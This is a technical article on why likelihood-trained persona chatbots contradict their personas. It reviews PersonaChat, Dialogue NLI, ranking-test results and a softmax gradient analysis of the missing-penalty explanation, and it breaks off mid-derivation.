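# Why supervised fine-tuning on persona dialogue leaves chatbots inconsistent

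## Persona dialogue data and likelihood training, 2015 to 2018

A persona-based chatbot receives a short description of a character, called a persona, and has to talk as that character would. The persona is usually a few plain sentences, such as "I am a writer" or "I have two cats". Developers mostly teach a chatbot to use its persona through supervised fine-tuning, in which they take a model that already produces fluent text and train it further on recorded conversations between people playing such characters. The resulting chatbots write fluently and often bring up their persona, but they also contradict it. They lack persona consistency, which requires a chatbot to say nothing that conflicts with its persona or its own earlier lines.

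*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the standard dataset for this task, includes a typical example. The chatbot's persona had five sentences: it was a writer, it wrote romance novels, it lived on a faraway island, it was an introvert and it had two cats. A person opened the conversation by mentioning a game of soccer and asking what the chatbot had been up to. The reply began "I do not have pets." This chatbot selected its replies from lines in its training data, so the sentence came from a person who had typed it while playing a different persona.

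### Answers from many speakers

Chatbots contradicted themselves before researchers began training them on persona dialogue. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) built an early chatbot that learned to converse from examples instead of hand-written rules. Their neural network read a message and then produced a reply, both one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They trained one version on helpdesk chats and another on film subtitles, where the task was to predict each of 62 million sentences from the one before it. The subtitle version said it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when asked "what do you do?"

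Vinyals and Le were not surprised by the inconsistency. They wrote that people do not talk in order to predict the next sentence, and that nothing in the model enforced consistency. The training data was also unlikely to teach it. Subtitles do not mark who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le assumed that each sentence came from a different character than the one before, and the data never identified two lines as coming from the same person.

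A year later Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, showed the same failure at length in a model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. Depending on how they phrased the question, the model answered that it lived in Los Angeles, Madrid or England. It also answered that it was born in Canada and grew up in Texas, and it gave its age as either 16 or 18. They explained that a chatbot that outputs the most likely reply gives a kind of consensus answer from everybody in the training data. The most likely answer to a question about cities need not come from the same people as the most likely answer to a question about countries. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a later and longer account of this work, also blames the combination of a training set full of different people and a procedure that always selects the most probable response.

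Li and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the model the speaker's identity as an input. They collected about 25 million short exchanges in which the replies came from 74,003 frequent Twitter users, and gave each user a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that the network receives at every step of producing a reply. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network to help predict what that user wrote. Users who write alike end up with similar embeddings, so the model can produce likely answers about facts a user never stated. If one British-sounding user has said that he lives in the UK, the model becomes more likely to give that answer for another.

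The gains were modest. Human judges compared pairs of answers from the new model with pairs from the old one, using questions whose answers ought to agree, such as which country and which city a person lives in. Excluding ties, they rated the new model at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7% of cases, against 50% expected by chance. They rated it clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases, and the old model in 1.6%. The new model's answers could still seem inconsistent. One simulated user lived in Jakarta, came from England, majored in business and had studied psychology. The method also needed at least 60 exchanges from the same person, and developers could not read the new model's embeddings or write one for a new character.

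### PersonaChat

Zhang and colleagues replaced the embedding with text. Their dataset, PersonaChat, came from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group of workers invented 1,155 personas, each with at least five sentences of no more than 15 words. They could write anything except facts about themselves. The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a persona, and asked the two to chat naturally and get to know each other. Neither could see the other's persona. Each person took six to eight turns, and the software rejected messages that copied a persona sentence outright.

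In one of these conversations, the first worker's persona read "I like to ski", "My wife does not like me anymore", "I have went to Mexico 4 times this year", "I hate Mexican food" and "I like to eat cheetos". The partner played an artist with four children, a new cat and a love of *Game of Thrones*. When the partner mentioned being about to watch the show with the children, the first worker asked how old they were. The partner said they ranged from 10 to 21, and the first worker replied, "I do not have children at the moment." The partner joked that this left all the popcorn for one person, and the first worker added, "And Cheetos at the moment!" The Cheetos came from the persona, but the worker made up the detail about not having children on the spot and had to stick to it from then on.

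The size of PersonaChat depends on the release. The original has 162,064 utterances in 10,907 conversations, of which the researchers reserved 1,000 conversations for validation and 968 for testing. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a second version, used in a public competition in 2018, with 17,878 training conversations, 131,438 training examples and a newly collected hidden test set of 1,015 conversations. The training data is almost certainly the same in both. Without the validation and test sets, the original has 8,939 conversations, exactly half of 17,878, and 131,438 utterances, the same as the number of examples in the competition version. The competition version seems to count every conversation twice, once from each speaker's side.

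### The likelihood loss

Training on such data needs a rule for deciding how wrong the model currently is. The usual rule is the likelihood loss, which Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, set out for dialogue. With the persona and the history written separately, it is:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid P, h, y_{<t})$$

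Here *P* is the set of persona sentences, *h* is the conversation so far, and *y* is the reply the human worker typed. The reply has *T* tokens, where *y_t* is the token at position *t* and *y_{<t}* is the tokens before it. The model's adjustable numbers are *θ*, and *p_θ* is the probability the model gives to a token in that context. If the model gives the human's next token a probability of 1, the logarithm is zero and the token adds nothing to the loss. Lower probabilities add more. Training changes *θ* in small steps that shrink the sum, which makes the human replies more probable under the model, so the method is also called maximum-likelihood training.

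The formula includes only the recorded reply, so it has no separate term for a contradictory one. During training, the chatbot always continues from a history and earlier tokens written by humans, but in use it has to continue from its own output.

Researchers usually report the result as perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, define it as one divided by the probability of the text, with a root taken to make texts of different lengths comparable. Suppose the recorded reply is "I have cats" and the model gives its three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The whole reply then has a probability of 1/64, and its perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A single token needs no root, so when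 Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, report a perplexity of 461.60 for the word "blonde", the model gave that word a probability of roughly 0.2%.

Perplexity falls whenever the likelihood loss per token falls, so it is a natural way to check whether this kind of training worked. It is a weaker check on the chatbot's quality. Jurafsky and Martin warn that lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance on the task the model is for.

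Reinforcement learning is another way to train the same model. The model is called a policy, which the online RLHF Book's *Definitions* describes as a probability distribution over possible replies to a prompt. A reward is a number that scores a reply. Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give +1 to a reply that mentions a love of hunting when the persona includes "i like to go hunting", and −1 to a reply about growing up in a very small town when the persona includes "i was born in london". Training makes positively rewarded replies more likely and negatively rewarded ones less likely. In on-policy training, the model has just generated those replies itself. An early chatbot by Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, learned this way from simulated conversations between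 two copies of itself, with rewards for being informative, coherent and easy to answer. Offline training instead uses a fixed collection of replies, whoever wrote them. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as using previously collected data without collecting more during training.

### What counts as a contradiction

Researchers borrowed three labels from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how two sentences are logically related, to describe whether a reply contradicts a persona: entailment, neutral and contradiction. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) applied them to sentences from PersonaChat. A sentence that mentions "my chess tournaments" entails "i like to play chess". A sentence about owning an older car is neutral towards "i have pets", since either could be true without the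 other. A sentence saying that the speaker does not enjoy preparing food contradicts "i like to cook with food i grow in my garden". *MoCoRP* (2025), a paper on persona-based dialogue, uses the same three labels.

The word "contradiction" is looser here than in logic. Somebody could be both a lawyer and a doctor, or look forward to a basketball game while generally disliking sporting events, but Welleck and colleagues count both pairs as contradictions because the same persona is unlikely to say both things. That seems right for a chatbot, since a human partner would notice the inconsistency, but it makes the label partly a matter of judgement.

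They also separate two kinds of error. A persona contradiction conflicts with the description the chatbot received, and it can happen in the very first reply, as with the writer who had two cats. The other kind conflicts with something the chatbot said earlier, and it can happen without a persona. Zhang and colleagues printed an example from a model that had no persona. It said it was allergic to pets, then that it had a cat which had been with it "through three wives", and then, when its partner objected, that it had no animals. Checking for a persona contradiction means comparing a reply with about five fixed sentences, while checking a reply against earlier lines takes more work as the conversation gets longer.

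### Conditioning on the persona

Zhang and colleagues trained several models on PersonaChat, some to generate replies and others to rank existing ones, with and without access to the persona. Putting the persona sentences before the conversation slightly worsened the perplexity of a plain generative model, which rose from 38.08 to 40.53. The Profile Memory model, which stored each persona sentence separately and could give weight to the relevant one, did better, at 34.54.

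The researchers then had people hold 100 conversations with each of the best models and rate the models, scoring consistency from 1 to 5. For persona detection, the raters saw two personas and picked the one they thought their partner had been playing, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Speaker | Persona given? | Consistency | Persona detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generative model | No | 2.98 | 0.51 |
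| Generative Profile Memory | Yes | 3.14 | 0.72 |
| Ranking model | No | 3.36 | 0.59 |
| Ranking model with profile memory | Yes | 3.44 | 0.81 |
| Human | Yes | 4.36 | 0.95 |

The detection scores are good evidence that the persona influenced the replies, but the evidence that it improved consistency is much weaker. Ratings varied so widely between conversations that, with 100 conversations per model, chance could have produced the gains of 0.16 and 0.08. Changing the training data made a far bigger difference. A model trained on Twitter scored 1.95 for consistency, about a point below the PersonaChat model that had no persona.

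Part of the benefit also came from matching words. A further group of workers had rewritten the personas, changing "I just got my nails done", for instance, to "I love to pamper myself on a regular basis". With these rewritten personas, Profile Memory's perplexity rose back to 38.21, no better than with no persona.

Persona data looked like the solution to inconsistency. Since 2015, researchers had blamed the problem on models that averaged over many speakers and had no information about which one to imitate. PersonaChat supplied that information in a form anyone could write in a minute, and the training method did not have to change. Zhang and colleagues reported that annotators rated models with personas as more consistent, though not more engaging. The remaining weaknesses seemed to come from small models and too little data.

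The ConvAI2 competition tested the hope that stronger models would help. Its best entries started from Transformers, a newer kind of neural network, already trained on large amounts of other text. The entry from the company Hugging Face reached a perplexity of 16.28 on the hidden test set, against 29.8 for the organisers' best generative baseline. Human partners picked out its persona 98% of the time, slightly above the 96% for human speakers. But Dinan and colleagues found that even the best competitors often failed to stay consistent over a few turns. One chatbot said it worked as a snowboard instructor, then said it worked for a food company. Another said it was a professional runner and also that it was "not very athletic".

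None of the competition's automatic scores could have detected this. Perplexity was computed only on the recorded human reply. For the second score, the model had to pick that reply out from 19 random ones, most of which it could reject as off topic. The third measured word overlap with the human reply, and the organisers found that a chatbot that always answered "i am you to do and your is like" would have beaten every entry on it.

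## How insensitivity to contradictions was measured, 2018 to 2020

Measuring how often a chatbot prefers a contradiction requires replies labelled as agreeing or conflicting with its persona, and PersonaChat had no such labels. Welleck and colleagues created Dialogue NLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs, and used the labels to build a test in which a chatbot chooses between replies that agree with its persona and replies that conflict with it. In two papers from 2019 and 2020, researchers used the same labels to examine chatbots trained with the likelihood loss. These chatbots often gave a contradictory reply a higher probability than a consistent one.

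### Labels from triples

Welleck and colleagues reduced each sentence to a triple of subject, relation and object. "I have a pet dog" becomes (i, have_pet, dog), and a line about listening to rock music becomes (i, like_music, rock). Mechanical Turk workers used drop-down menus to choose triples for 10,832 persona sentences. The menus offered about 60 relations, such as has_profession, favorite_color and physical_attribute.

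Software assigned triples to the lines that people typed in conversation. For each persona sentence, it searched everything said by speakers whose persona included that sentence. It gave a line the sentence's triple if the line contained the triple's object, or if the line's words were similar enough to those of the sentence. "No, but my dog sometimes does" was therefore labeled (i, have_pet, dog).

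Fixed rules then turned pairs of triples into labels. Two sentences with the same triple entail each other. A contradiction can arise in three ways:

- The relations are opposites, as with liking and disliking country music.
- The relation normally has one value and the objects differ, as with a police officer and a baseball player.
- The sentences differ in a number, as with three sisters and four sisters.

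Neutral pairs include greetings, two different facts from one persona, and unrelated facts, such as owning a car and owning a pet. The training set has 310,110 pairs, including 110,110 contradictions, and 71% of the contradictions come from differing objects.

This method is inexpensive, but it makes many mistakes. In Hugging Face's copy of the data, "i have over 600 movies" is labeled as contradicting "i have over six hundred and six movies". A sentence about an out-of-work farmhand is labeled as entailing one about someone who has never had a job, because both carry the triple (i, job_status, unemployed). Another speaker offered the help of two parents who "are both doctors". The software recorded that the speaker wanted to be a doctor, so the sentence was labeled as contradicting someone's wish to become a fashion designer.

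Welleck and colleagues checked the labels by showing each of the 16,500 test pairs to three people, keeping a pair if at least two of them agreed with its label. That left 12,376 pairs, or 75%. People confirmed 71% of the contradictions, the lowest rate for any label, and 80% of the entailments. Shea and Yu later reused the triples to train a chatbot. They found that a triple sometimes missed relevant information in a longer persona sentence, and added a separate NLI classifier to filter the data.

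The labels also cover only the kind of fact that people put in a persona. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, criticised Dialogue NLI on both grounds and collected a dataset called DECODE, in which people deliberately ended 17,713 conversations with a contradiction. They then trained the same detector on each dataset and tested it on live chatbot conversations, half of which ended with the chatbot contradicting itself, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored 75.26% after training on Dialogue NLI and 84.69% after training on DECODE. Researchers still use both datasets, and *MoCoRP* describes them as a basis for work on consistency.

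### Ranking 31 replies

The ranking test starts from a real reply in PersonaChat that expresses a fact from the speaker's persona. Welleck and colleagues added 30 other lines: ten with the same triple as the reply, ten with a conflicting triple and ten chosen at random. The chatbot ranks all 31 candidates based on the persona and the conversation. Contradict@1 is the share of cases in which a contradictory candidate ranks first. Entail@1 is the same measure for the entailing candidates, and Hits@1 for the real reply. The test has 542 dialogues.

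In one dialogue, the chatbot's persona worked in retail, loved country music and drove an economical SUV. The chatbot had asked about a new Taylor Swift song, and its partner had praised the song. The two candidate replies that the chatbot ranked highest were "yes . i do not like country though ." and "i hate country music . you ?"

Welleck and colleagues tested a chatbot that selects its replies from a list of candidates, the type that had done best on PersonaChat. Its Contradict@1 was 32.5% for facts about what the speaker has, 17.6% for likes and 8.0% for attributes. Choosing at random among the 31 candidates, 10 of which were contradictions, would give 32.3%, so the chatbot did no better than chance on the first group and much better on the other two.

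Kim and colleagues ran the test on three chatbots that generate their replies. ControlSeq2Seq had first learned from Twitter conversations. TransferTransfo was the Hugging Face entry that had done very well in the ConvAI2 competition. Blender, from 2020, was the most advanced open chatbot of its time, though they used its smallest version, with 90 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). All three had learned from PersonaChat with the likelihood loss and ranked the candidates by perplexity, least surprising first.

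| Chatbot | Perplexity on PersonaChat | Real reply first (Hits@1) | Entailing reply first (Entail@1) | Contradictory reply first (Contradict@1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | 22.9 | 7.9% | 27.9% | 46.3% |
| TransferTransfo | 17.6 | 11.1% | 26.4% | 46.5% |
| Blender | 12.0 | 18.8% | 27.3% | 42.4% |
| Random choice | – | 3.2% | 32.3% | 32.3% |

Kim and colleagues stressed that all three chatbots picked contradictory replies much more often than the real one. That comparison makes the chatbots look worse than they are, because there were ten contradictory candidates and only one real reply. The chatbots picked the real reply 2.4 to 5.8 times as often as chance would predict. Blender ranked the real reply first in 18.8% of cases and each contradictory candidate first in about 4.2% on average.

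Comparing contradictory with entailing candidates is fairer, since there are ten of each. When one of these 20 ranked first, it was contradictory 61% to 64% of the time. All three Contradict@1 scores are also at least 10 points above the random rate, and with 542 dialogues, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 points.

Random choice among all 31 candidates is still not quite the right baseline. Most of the ten random candidates are unrelated to the conversation, so a chatbot can reject them without checking for consistency. A chatbot that rejected all ten and picked at random from the other 21 would have a Contradict@1 of 47.6%, close to the scores of the real chatbots. The real chatbots therefore seem to have learned to choose replies on the right topic, but not to avoid contradictions.

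Better language modelling hardly improved consistency. From ControlSeq2Seq to Blender, perplexity fell by almost half and Hits@1 more than doubled, but Contradict@1 fell by only 4 points and Entail@1 did not rise.

One weakness of the test, noise in its labels, could affect these numbers. If people would confirm only 71% of the contradictory candidates, as in the Dialogue NLI test set, real contradictions might rank first 30% to 33% of the time. The random rate would fall in the same proportion, to 23%, so the chatbots would still do worse than chance.

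The other weakness is that a consistent reply can still be a bad one. Welleck and colleagues took the candidates from other people's conversations and chose them by triple, without checking whether they answered the last message. In the country music example, one consistent candidate was "i really like country . do you have any pets ?", a strange response to someone talking about Taylor Swift. A chatbot could reasonably give that line a low probability. But the contradictory candidates also come from other conversations, so poor fit should hurt both groups about equally. Poor fit could hide a preference for consistent replies, but it is a less convincing explanation for contradictory replies ranking higher.

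### The probability of single words

Kim and colleagues then used the triples to find the word in each top-ranked contradictory reply that contradicted the persona, and its counterpart in the real reply. The contradicting words had an average perplexity of 106.7, compared with 280.1 for their counterparts, which means the chatbots on average assigned the contradicting words a higher probability.

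In an example from Kim and colleagues, the persona includes the sentence "I am a blonde girl with short hair." The real reply was "I have really short hair and it is blonde", and the contradictory one was "What color is your hair? Mine is brown". "Brown" had a perplexity of 17.25, or a probability of about 5.8%, while "blonde" had a probability of roughly 0.2%. They concluded that the chatbots behaved more like plain language models than models with a persona.

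The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two words follow different text. The next word is almost certainly a colour after "What color is your hair? Mine is", but it could just as well be "curly" or "thick" after "I have really short hair and it is". Testing whether the chatbot gave the wrong colour a higher probability would require comparing "brown" and "blonde" after the same words.

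There is also a selection effect. Kim and colleagues took the contradicting words from replies that had ranked first because they had the lowest perplexity of all 31 candidates, so those words were likely to have low perplexities whatever they meant. The real replies had not been selected this way.

The rest of the example suggests that the colour did not decide the ranking. From the perplexities Kim and colleagues print for each word, one can calculate a perplexity of about 4.6 for the whole contradictory reply and 12.2 for the real one. If "brown" and "blonde" swapped perplexities, the contradictory reply would still have the lower perplexity, at 6.7 against 8.4. The real reply's perplexity is higher mainly because of "have", "really" and "it", which contradict nothing but are hard to predict. The persona also seems to have had some effect. After "I have really", the chatbot gave "short"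 a probability of 56%, most likely because the persona mentions short hair.

### Consistent and contradictory lines after the same context

Li and colleagues had made a more controlled comparison a few months earlier, in *Don't Say That!* They fine-tuned a Transformer, pretrained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples, on the ConvAI2 version of PersonaChat with the likelihood loss, then measured its perplexity on lines with different labels. Its perplexity on ordinary PersonaChat replies was 11.4, about as good as the best systems of the time.

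Li and colleagues used two tasks. In the simpler one, they gave the model one sentence from a Dialogue NLI pair as context and measured the perplexity it assigned to the other. In the full-dialogue task, they gave it a persona and a conversation, then measured the perplexity of a following line that agreed with them, contradicted them or did neither. They also ran both tasks as a choice between a contradictory line and a non-contradictory one, counting the line with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Guessing would give 50%.

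The entailing lines fell into two groups. Those labeled "entailing" had appeared in the same PersonaChat conversation as the context sentence, so they were natural things to say. Those labeled "triple-entailing" only shared a triple with the context sentence.

| Type of line | Perplexity, two sentences | Chosen over a contradiction | Perplexity, full dialogue | Chosen over a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
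| Entailing | 8.54 | 72% | – | – |
| Triple-entailing | 17.5 | 41% | 23.3 | 66.5% |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 18% | 45.1 | 36.8% |
| Contradictory | 12.5 | – | 35.9 | – |

On the two-sentence task, the model assigned contradictions a higher probability than any other lines except the natural entailing ones. Li and colleagues attributed this to word overlap, since contradictory lines tend to repeat many words from the context and the model did not penalize them for making no sense there.

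One of their examples makes it very plausible that copying lowers the perplexity of contradictions. The context was a sentence about working in real estate for 12 years, which "sucked up a lot of time". The contradictory line was nearly the same sentence with "fifteen" in place of "12", and its perplexity was only 3.1. A consistent line that put the same fact in other words had a perplexity of 3.9. A model that tends to copy will favour the contradictory line. Dialogue NLI contains many such near-copies, because its number contradictions come from changing one number in an existing sentence. Number contradictions make up 1,000 of the 5,700 contradictions in the original test set.

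Word overlap explains less of the ranking test's results. Kim and colleagues scored the top candidates' overlap with the persona using ROUGE-1, a standard measure of shared words. The contradictory replies that ranked first scored 16.3, against 15.7 for the real replies and 15.3 for the highest-ranked entailing ones. The contradictory replies had the most overlap, as expected, but the difference was small.

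A neutral line is often about something else entirely, so a model may pick a contradictory line over it just because the contradictory line is on topic. The triple-entailing lines are a better comparison. The model chose them over contradictions only 41% of the time after a single sentence, and 66.5% of the time when it had a persona and a conversation to go on. Li and colleagues described the full-dialogue results as similar, but on this comparison the model did clearly better than guessing. One possible reason is that a contradictory line stands out less as a copy when the context is longer.

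This also fits badly with the ranking test, where contradictory candidates ranked first more often than entailing ones. But Li and colleagues compared lines in pairs, while the ranking test records only which of the 31 candidates ranks first. One very predictable contradiction is enough to take first place, even if the other nine contradictory candidates rank low.

Li and colleagues also printed examples that keep the reply fixed and change the context, so differences in wording between replies can't affect the comparison. In one context the speaker says "I do not like running though", and in the other "I do like running though". The reply "I love running" had a perplexity of 25.5 after the first and 26.2 after the second, so the model gave it a very slightly higher probability when it was a contradiction. The context had a much larger effect on "I despise running", and in the right direction,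 with a perplexity of 29.9 when it was consistent and 42.8 when it was not. Two selected examples are little evidence of how often each result occurs, but a test of thousands of such pairs would measure insensitivity much more cleanly than either the ranking test or the average perplexities.

### Contradictions in generated replies

A generative chatbot writes its own reply and may never produce any of the lines in these tests. Nie and colleagues raised this objection to *Don't Say That!*, noting that it reported perplexity but didn't measure what the model generated. The objection applies less to Welleck and colleagues' chatbot, which also chooses from existing lines in normal use. They had people hold 100 conversations with it and mark its contradictions. About a quarter of its lines contradicted either its persona or something it had said before.

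Generative chatbots seem to contradict their personas much less often in ordinary conversation than in the ranking test. Kim and colleagues had people rate TransferTransfo's generated replies in 250 PersonaChat conversations, with 1 for a consistent reply, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a contradiction. The average was 0.53, which means a contradiction rate of 23.5% if no replies were neutral, and less if some were. That is at most about half of TransferTransfo's Contradict@1 of 46.5%. Part of the gap probably arises because the ranking test only uses moments when the real speaker mentioned a persona fact.

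Blender's developers saw even less of a problem, describing its contradictions in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) as occasional and less common in the larger versions. They suspected that unusual questions would bring out more. Their test conversations had only 14 turns and were mostly small talk between people getting to know each other.

In 764 conversations between people and various chatbots, Nie and colleagues found that 381 of 8,933 utterances, or 4.3%, were contradictions. This rate does not represent ordinary conversation, because the researchers had told some of the people to provoke the chatbots. They then had the 2.7-billion-parameter version of Blender write new replies at selected points in its conversations, where half of the original replies had been contradictions. Human judges found contradictions in 38.3% of the new replies when Blender searched for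 the most likely reply, and in 31.8% when it chose its words partly at random. A chatbot can therefore seem fairly consistent over a whole conversation but often contradict itself at the points where its earlier statements matter.

Detectors can count contradictions in large numbers of generated replies, but those trained on human-written examples can miss contradictions that chatbots produce. *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024) reports on a detector that was 95.2% accurate on contradictions written by people but only 54.0% accurate on the replies of one chatbot. This is also a concern for the ranking test, because people wrote all of its candidates.

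In *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022) avoided most of this difficulty by asking yes-or-no questions. They gave a chatbot one of its own earlier lines, such as "Yeah I'm in North Carolina", followed by a question from its partner, either "Are you in North Carolina?" or "Aren't you in South Carolina?" The chatbot generated its ten most likely replies, and a classifier labeled each one yes or no.

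Sato and colleagues reported two numbers for each chatbot: the share of questions for which at least one of the ten replies was consistent, and the average share of consistent replies among those questions. The second number was above 50% for every chatbot they tested, which they took as a sign that the chatbots leaned towards consistency. But that number overstates consistency because it excludes the questions for which no reply was consistent. Multiplying the two numbers gives the average share of consistent replies across all questions. For the 3-billion-parameter Blender, this was 70.5% when the right answer was yes and 56.6% when it was no. For 23% of the questions that called for a no, all ten of its replies were contradictions.

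They also fine-tuned the same Blender further with the likelihood loss, as a baseline for another method. This made it much more likely to say no. Its replies were consistent 40.6% of the time when the right answer was yes, and 75.6% when it was no. Before this fine-tuning, Blender said yes 27 percentage points more often when yes was correct than when it was wrong. Afterwards the difference was 16 points, so the extra likelihood training had made its answers depend less on what it had just said.

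## The missing-penalty explanation and how far it holds

The most common explanation for this insensitivity is that likelihood training includes no penalty for contradictions. Shea and Yu write that supervised fine-tuning encourages replies that agree with the persona, but that chatbots trained this way are "never punished for uttering contradictions". Li and colleagues reasoned similarly in *Don't Say That!*, where they added a second loss to lower the probability of text that a chatbot should avoid.

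The explanation is correct that the likelihood loss depends only on the probabilities of the recorded tokens. If the persona is blonde and the model gives "blonde" a probability of 5%, the loss is the same whether the other 95% went to "brown" or to "golden". Shea and Yu cite Kim and colleagues for the resulting insensitivity, but Kim and colleagues only measured it and did not test whether a missing penalty caused it.

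### The gradient on each token

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) make a general version of the argument in *ORPO*, a paper on a different fine-tuning method. They write that the likelihood loss gives "no direct penalty" to tokens other than the recorded one. It does penalize them indirectly, because probabilities have to sum to 1, so a model can't make one token more likely without making others less likely.

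The size of this effect follows from how a language model produces probabilities. The network gives each token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z_i*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the recorded token is *y*, the loss at that position is:

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient shows how the loss changes when one score changes. The first term, −*z_y*, contributes −1 for the recorded token and nothing for the others. The derivative of the second term with respect to *z_i* is *p_i*. Together they give:

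$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i = y \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training moves each score against its gradient, so it raises the recorded token's score in proportion to 1 − *p_y* and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. Yi Ren's thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives the same expression for fine-tuning large language models.

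Suppose a model has to complete "My hair is" with one of three colours. The persona is blonde, and the recorded word is "blonde". The table shows one training step of size 1, applied directly to the scores for simplicity. In a real network, training changes the weights, which in turn changes the scores.

| Colour | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde (recorded) | 5% | +0.95 | 18% |
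| Brown | 60% | −0.60 | 47% |
| Black | 35% | −0.35 | 35% |

Training clearly lowers the probability of "brown", which contradicts the persona, so "never punished" is too strong. But the probability of "black", which also contradicts the persona, hardly changes. The score of "black" falls, but the score of "brown" falls further, so part of the probability that "brown" loses goes to "black". With a step a tenth of the size, the probability of "black" would rise from 35% to 35.3%.

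### Why the indirect penalty is weak

The penalty on a token depends on its current probability, not its meaning. If the model had given the 60% to "golden", which fits a blonde persona, training would have pushed "golden" down just as hard as it pushed "brown". Training barely pushes down a contradiction with a probability of 1%. The penalties on all the wrong tokens add up to 1 − *p_y*, so their total also shrinks as the probability of the recorded word rises.

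The penalty also applies directly only in contexts that appear in the training data. In Kim and colleagues' example, the real reply ended with "I have really short hair and it is blonde", while the contradictory candidate was "What color is your hair? Mine is brown". Training on the real reply would lower the score of "brown" in place of "blonde", but it would not directly change the score of "brown" after "Mine is", a phrase the real reply doesn't contain. The model would have to generalise from one sentence to the other.

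Lines from other people can cancel the penalty. Suppose 60% of the speakers in the training data have brown hair, 35% have black hair and 5% have blonde hair. Suppose also that the model ignores the persona and predicts the colours in those proportions after "My hair is". In 60% of cases the recorded word is "brown", and training raises the score for "brown" by 0.40. In the other 40%, training lowers it by 0.60. The average change is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60, which is zero. The model therefore stays at 60% brown, 35% black and 5% blonde, whatever persona it receives. This is the consensus answer that Li, Galley and colleagues described in 2016.

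If the model does use the persona, the updates no longer cancel, because the speakers who say "brown" mostly have personas with brown hair. How well the indirect penalty works therefore depends on how much the model has already learned to rely on the persona, so the missing penalty and the neglected persona are not really rival explanations.

Training on a consistent reply can even make a contradictory one more likely, because the two often share most of their words. Suppose a model gives the opening "My hair is" a probability of 1%, and training on "My hair is blonde" raises this to 3%. With the colour probabilities from the table, the probability of the whole sentence "My hair is blonde" rises from 0.05% to 0.55%, and that of "My hair is brown" rises from 0.6% to 1.4%. The model is now better at choosing the colour, since brown is about 2.5 times as likely as blonde, down from 12 times.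 But it is also more than twice as likely to contradict its persona by producing "My hair is brown", because it produces the opening more often.

### What happens to replies outside the training data

Hong and colleagues observed a similar effect in a real model. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which each prompt has one reply that people preferred and one that they rejected. When they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred replies, the probabilities of both kinds of reply rose together, and the rejected replies sometimes ended up more likely. They attributed this to the lack of a penalty for unwanted replies.

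The experiment shows that fine-tuning on good replies can raise the probability of bad ones, but it doesn't show that the model learned nothing about the difference between them. Both replies answer the same prompt in the style of an AI assistant, so both should become more likely while the model is still learning that style. The rejected replies were also just the ones people liked less, and did not necessarily contradict anything.

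Later work suggests that the joint rise is partly a feature of early training. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how training on one reply changes the probability of others, and the thesis describes these experiments in detail. They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred replies, then followed several types of reply to 500 of the prompts:

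- The recorded replies became steadily more likely.
- Rephrasings of the recorded replies became more likely at first and less likely later.
- Ungrammatical sentences became less likely throughout.
- Recorded replies to *other* training prompts became steadily more likely, though more slowly than the correct ones.

The thesis explains these curves with two opposing effects. Learning one reply raises the probability of similar replies, while the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 lowers the probability of all other replies. The first effect weakens as the model becomes confident in the recorded reply, and the second then outweighs it. This is good evidence that the indirect penalty exists and can eventually reduce the probability of close alternatives.

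But the last type of reply is an exception, and it matters most for persona dialogue. Training also makes a reply to another prompt more likely, because the model is learning that reply in its own context. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. According to the thesis, the effect should be stronger when the prompts are similar. PersonaChat looks like a particularly bad case. Nearly every conversation is between two strangers getting to know each other, so a line about somebody else's brown hair fits the conversation well and is wrong only because of the persona. Ren and Sutherland did not use persona data, though, so this is an extrapolation from their results.

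### Perfect training would not need a penalty

There is a more basic objection to the missing-penalty explanation. If *q* is the distribution of human replies in a given context and *p_θ* is the model's distribution, the average likelihood loss is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

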